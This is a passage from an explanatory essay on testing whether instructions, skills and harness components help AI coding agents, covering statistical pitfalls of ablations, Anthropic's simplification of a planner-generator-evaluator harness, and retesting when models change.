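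Even when each task is run several times, a count of the tasks an instruction has harmed can mislead. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, imagines two identical arms that each have a 50% chance of passing any task on each run. With three runs of each task per arm, about 34% of tasks will appear to get worse in the second arm by chance. The engineer should rerun the apparent losses before rewriting anything to fix them.

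A shop that changes its database once a week would need more than six years to collect 340 real changes. It can instead create variations of past changes, or accept a test that detects only large effects. With 40 tasks, if the outcome changes on 20% of them, the smallest difference the shop could reliably detect is about 18 percentage points. Each group of cases has a similar limit, so a small group of unforeseen cases can reveal a serious failure without ruling out a modest one.

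### How Anthropic simplified a harness

In March 2026, Anthropic described how it removed parts of a harness that built whole applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. A planner agent expanded the prompt into a specification. A generator built one feature at a time in stages called sprints, and an evaluator clicked through the running application after each sprint. If the work fell below a threshold on any criterion, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

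An earlier version of the harness periodically started a fresh agent with a written handover, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and Anthropic dropped the resets.

Anthropic then compared the three-agent harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program that makes retro video games. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart* gives the time and cost of each run.

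| Setup | Model | Application | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | Game maker | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Planner, sprints and evaluator | Claude Opus 4.5 | Game maker | 6 hours | $200 |
| Planner and evaluator, no sprints | Claude Opus 4.6 | Music program | About 4 hours | $124 |

The single agent's game maker looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced playable games, though with rough physics and at least one wall too high to jump.

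Anthropic first tried making radical cuts to the harness. The results got worse, and nobody could tell which missing part was responsible. Anthropic then removed one component at a time. By then it had released Opus 4.6, which could work coherently for over two hours without sprints, so it removed the sprints. It kept the planner because the generator built applications with fewer features without it.

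The evaluator stayed too, but checked the work only towards the end. It had become an unnecessary expense on tasks that Opus 4.6 handled reliably, but it still found serious gaps on harder ones. In the music program, for example, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't record anything.

Anthropic's method is better evidence than its numbers. The $200 and $124 runs used different models and built different applications, so the comparison doesn't show that removing sprints caused the saving. Anthropic reports no matched run of Opus 4.6 with sprints. It judged quality by using the applications and reading the logs, which was enough to notice that a game didn't work but could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

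### Common errors in removal tests

Changing several things at once again made problems harder to trace in the Claude Code complaints. Besides adding the line on length, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort and introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline.

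Removing lines one at a time can give misleading results when instructions overlap. If the instruction to back up staging appears in both the context file and a skill, deleting either copy changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary. Deleting both might stop the backups. After testing lines separately, the engineer should test the final set of instructions as a whole.

An engineer who reads the failures, rewrites the instruction and reruns the same tasks will often see a better score, because the instruction now fits those tasks. Jarmak recommends setting some tasks aside before the work begins and using them only for the final decision. If someone revises the instruction in response to failures on the reserved tasks, the team needs new ones.

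A test that measures only whether an agent follows its instructions rewards it for following bad ones. In the invented results, an agent that followed step 4 perfectly would still fail most of the unforeseen cases. Adherence alone can determine whether to keep a step only when the step is itself the requirement, as with the notice a bank must give by phone.

Analyzing only the runs in which the agent opened the skill can also mislead. Zhang gives the example of an imaginary skill that has no effect but that the agent happens to open only in runs that succeed. Comparing those runs with independent runs without the skill makes it appear to add 50 points. Jarmak, however, wants to exclude tasks on which the agent never uses the component, having seen an agent work for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. Evaluators can address both concerns by using pilot runs to choose the tasks and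 then counting every run in the main test.

The shop should also decide in advance what result would lead it to keep or delete the line. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind for a system that warns a coding agent against rebuilding something that already exists. The warnings would be switched off for 14 days, but the system would still log when each one would have appeared. If the agent duplicated work two or more times, and had done so less often in the previous fortnight at a similar workload, the result would support the warnings. If it duplicated nothing despite at least five suppressed warnings, the result would count against them. Any other result would be inconclusive, since two weeks without duplicated work may only mean that the agent had no occasion to duplicate any.

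### When to test again

A test result applies only to the model tested. When Yang and Fan compared the effects of the same skills on the same projects across models, the correlation between any two models was at most 0.12, so one model's result was almost useless for predicting another's. In one case, a database skill raised Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate by 33 points and lowered DeepSeek's and Qwen's by 22. The shop should repeat its tests whenever it changes models, even if it moves to a cheaper model from the same company.

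Deleted instructions also need rechecking. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the context resets as an example of an assumption that became outdated, but Fable 5's reaction to token countdowns suggests that the behavior the resets were meant to correct can return. A team can check for this if it keeps the test tasks for each instruction it deletes.

Changes outside the model can also reverse a decision to keep or remove an instruction. For example, a database upgrade or a new tool could make a written warning redundant. A new kind of failure in real work should become a test case straight away, since the instruction's author may not have foreseen it.

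Repeating the full test for every small edit would cost too much for most teams. The shop could run a few dozen cases from all three groups after each edit, and the full set when it adopts a new model, which may happen often. According to Bowne-Anderson, the developers of the agent Manus rebuilt its architecture five times in one year.

Tools can automate much of this work. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes one that helps authors check whether a skill still works with a new model. NVIDIA has released a similar tool and used it to test more than 300 of its own skills, running the tests with and without each skill in two harnesses. The shop still has to supply cases the skill's author didn't foresee, because tests that a tool builds from the skill's own text are likely to reflect the author's assumptions.
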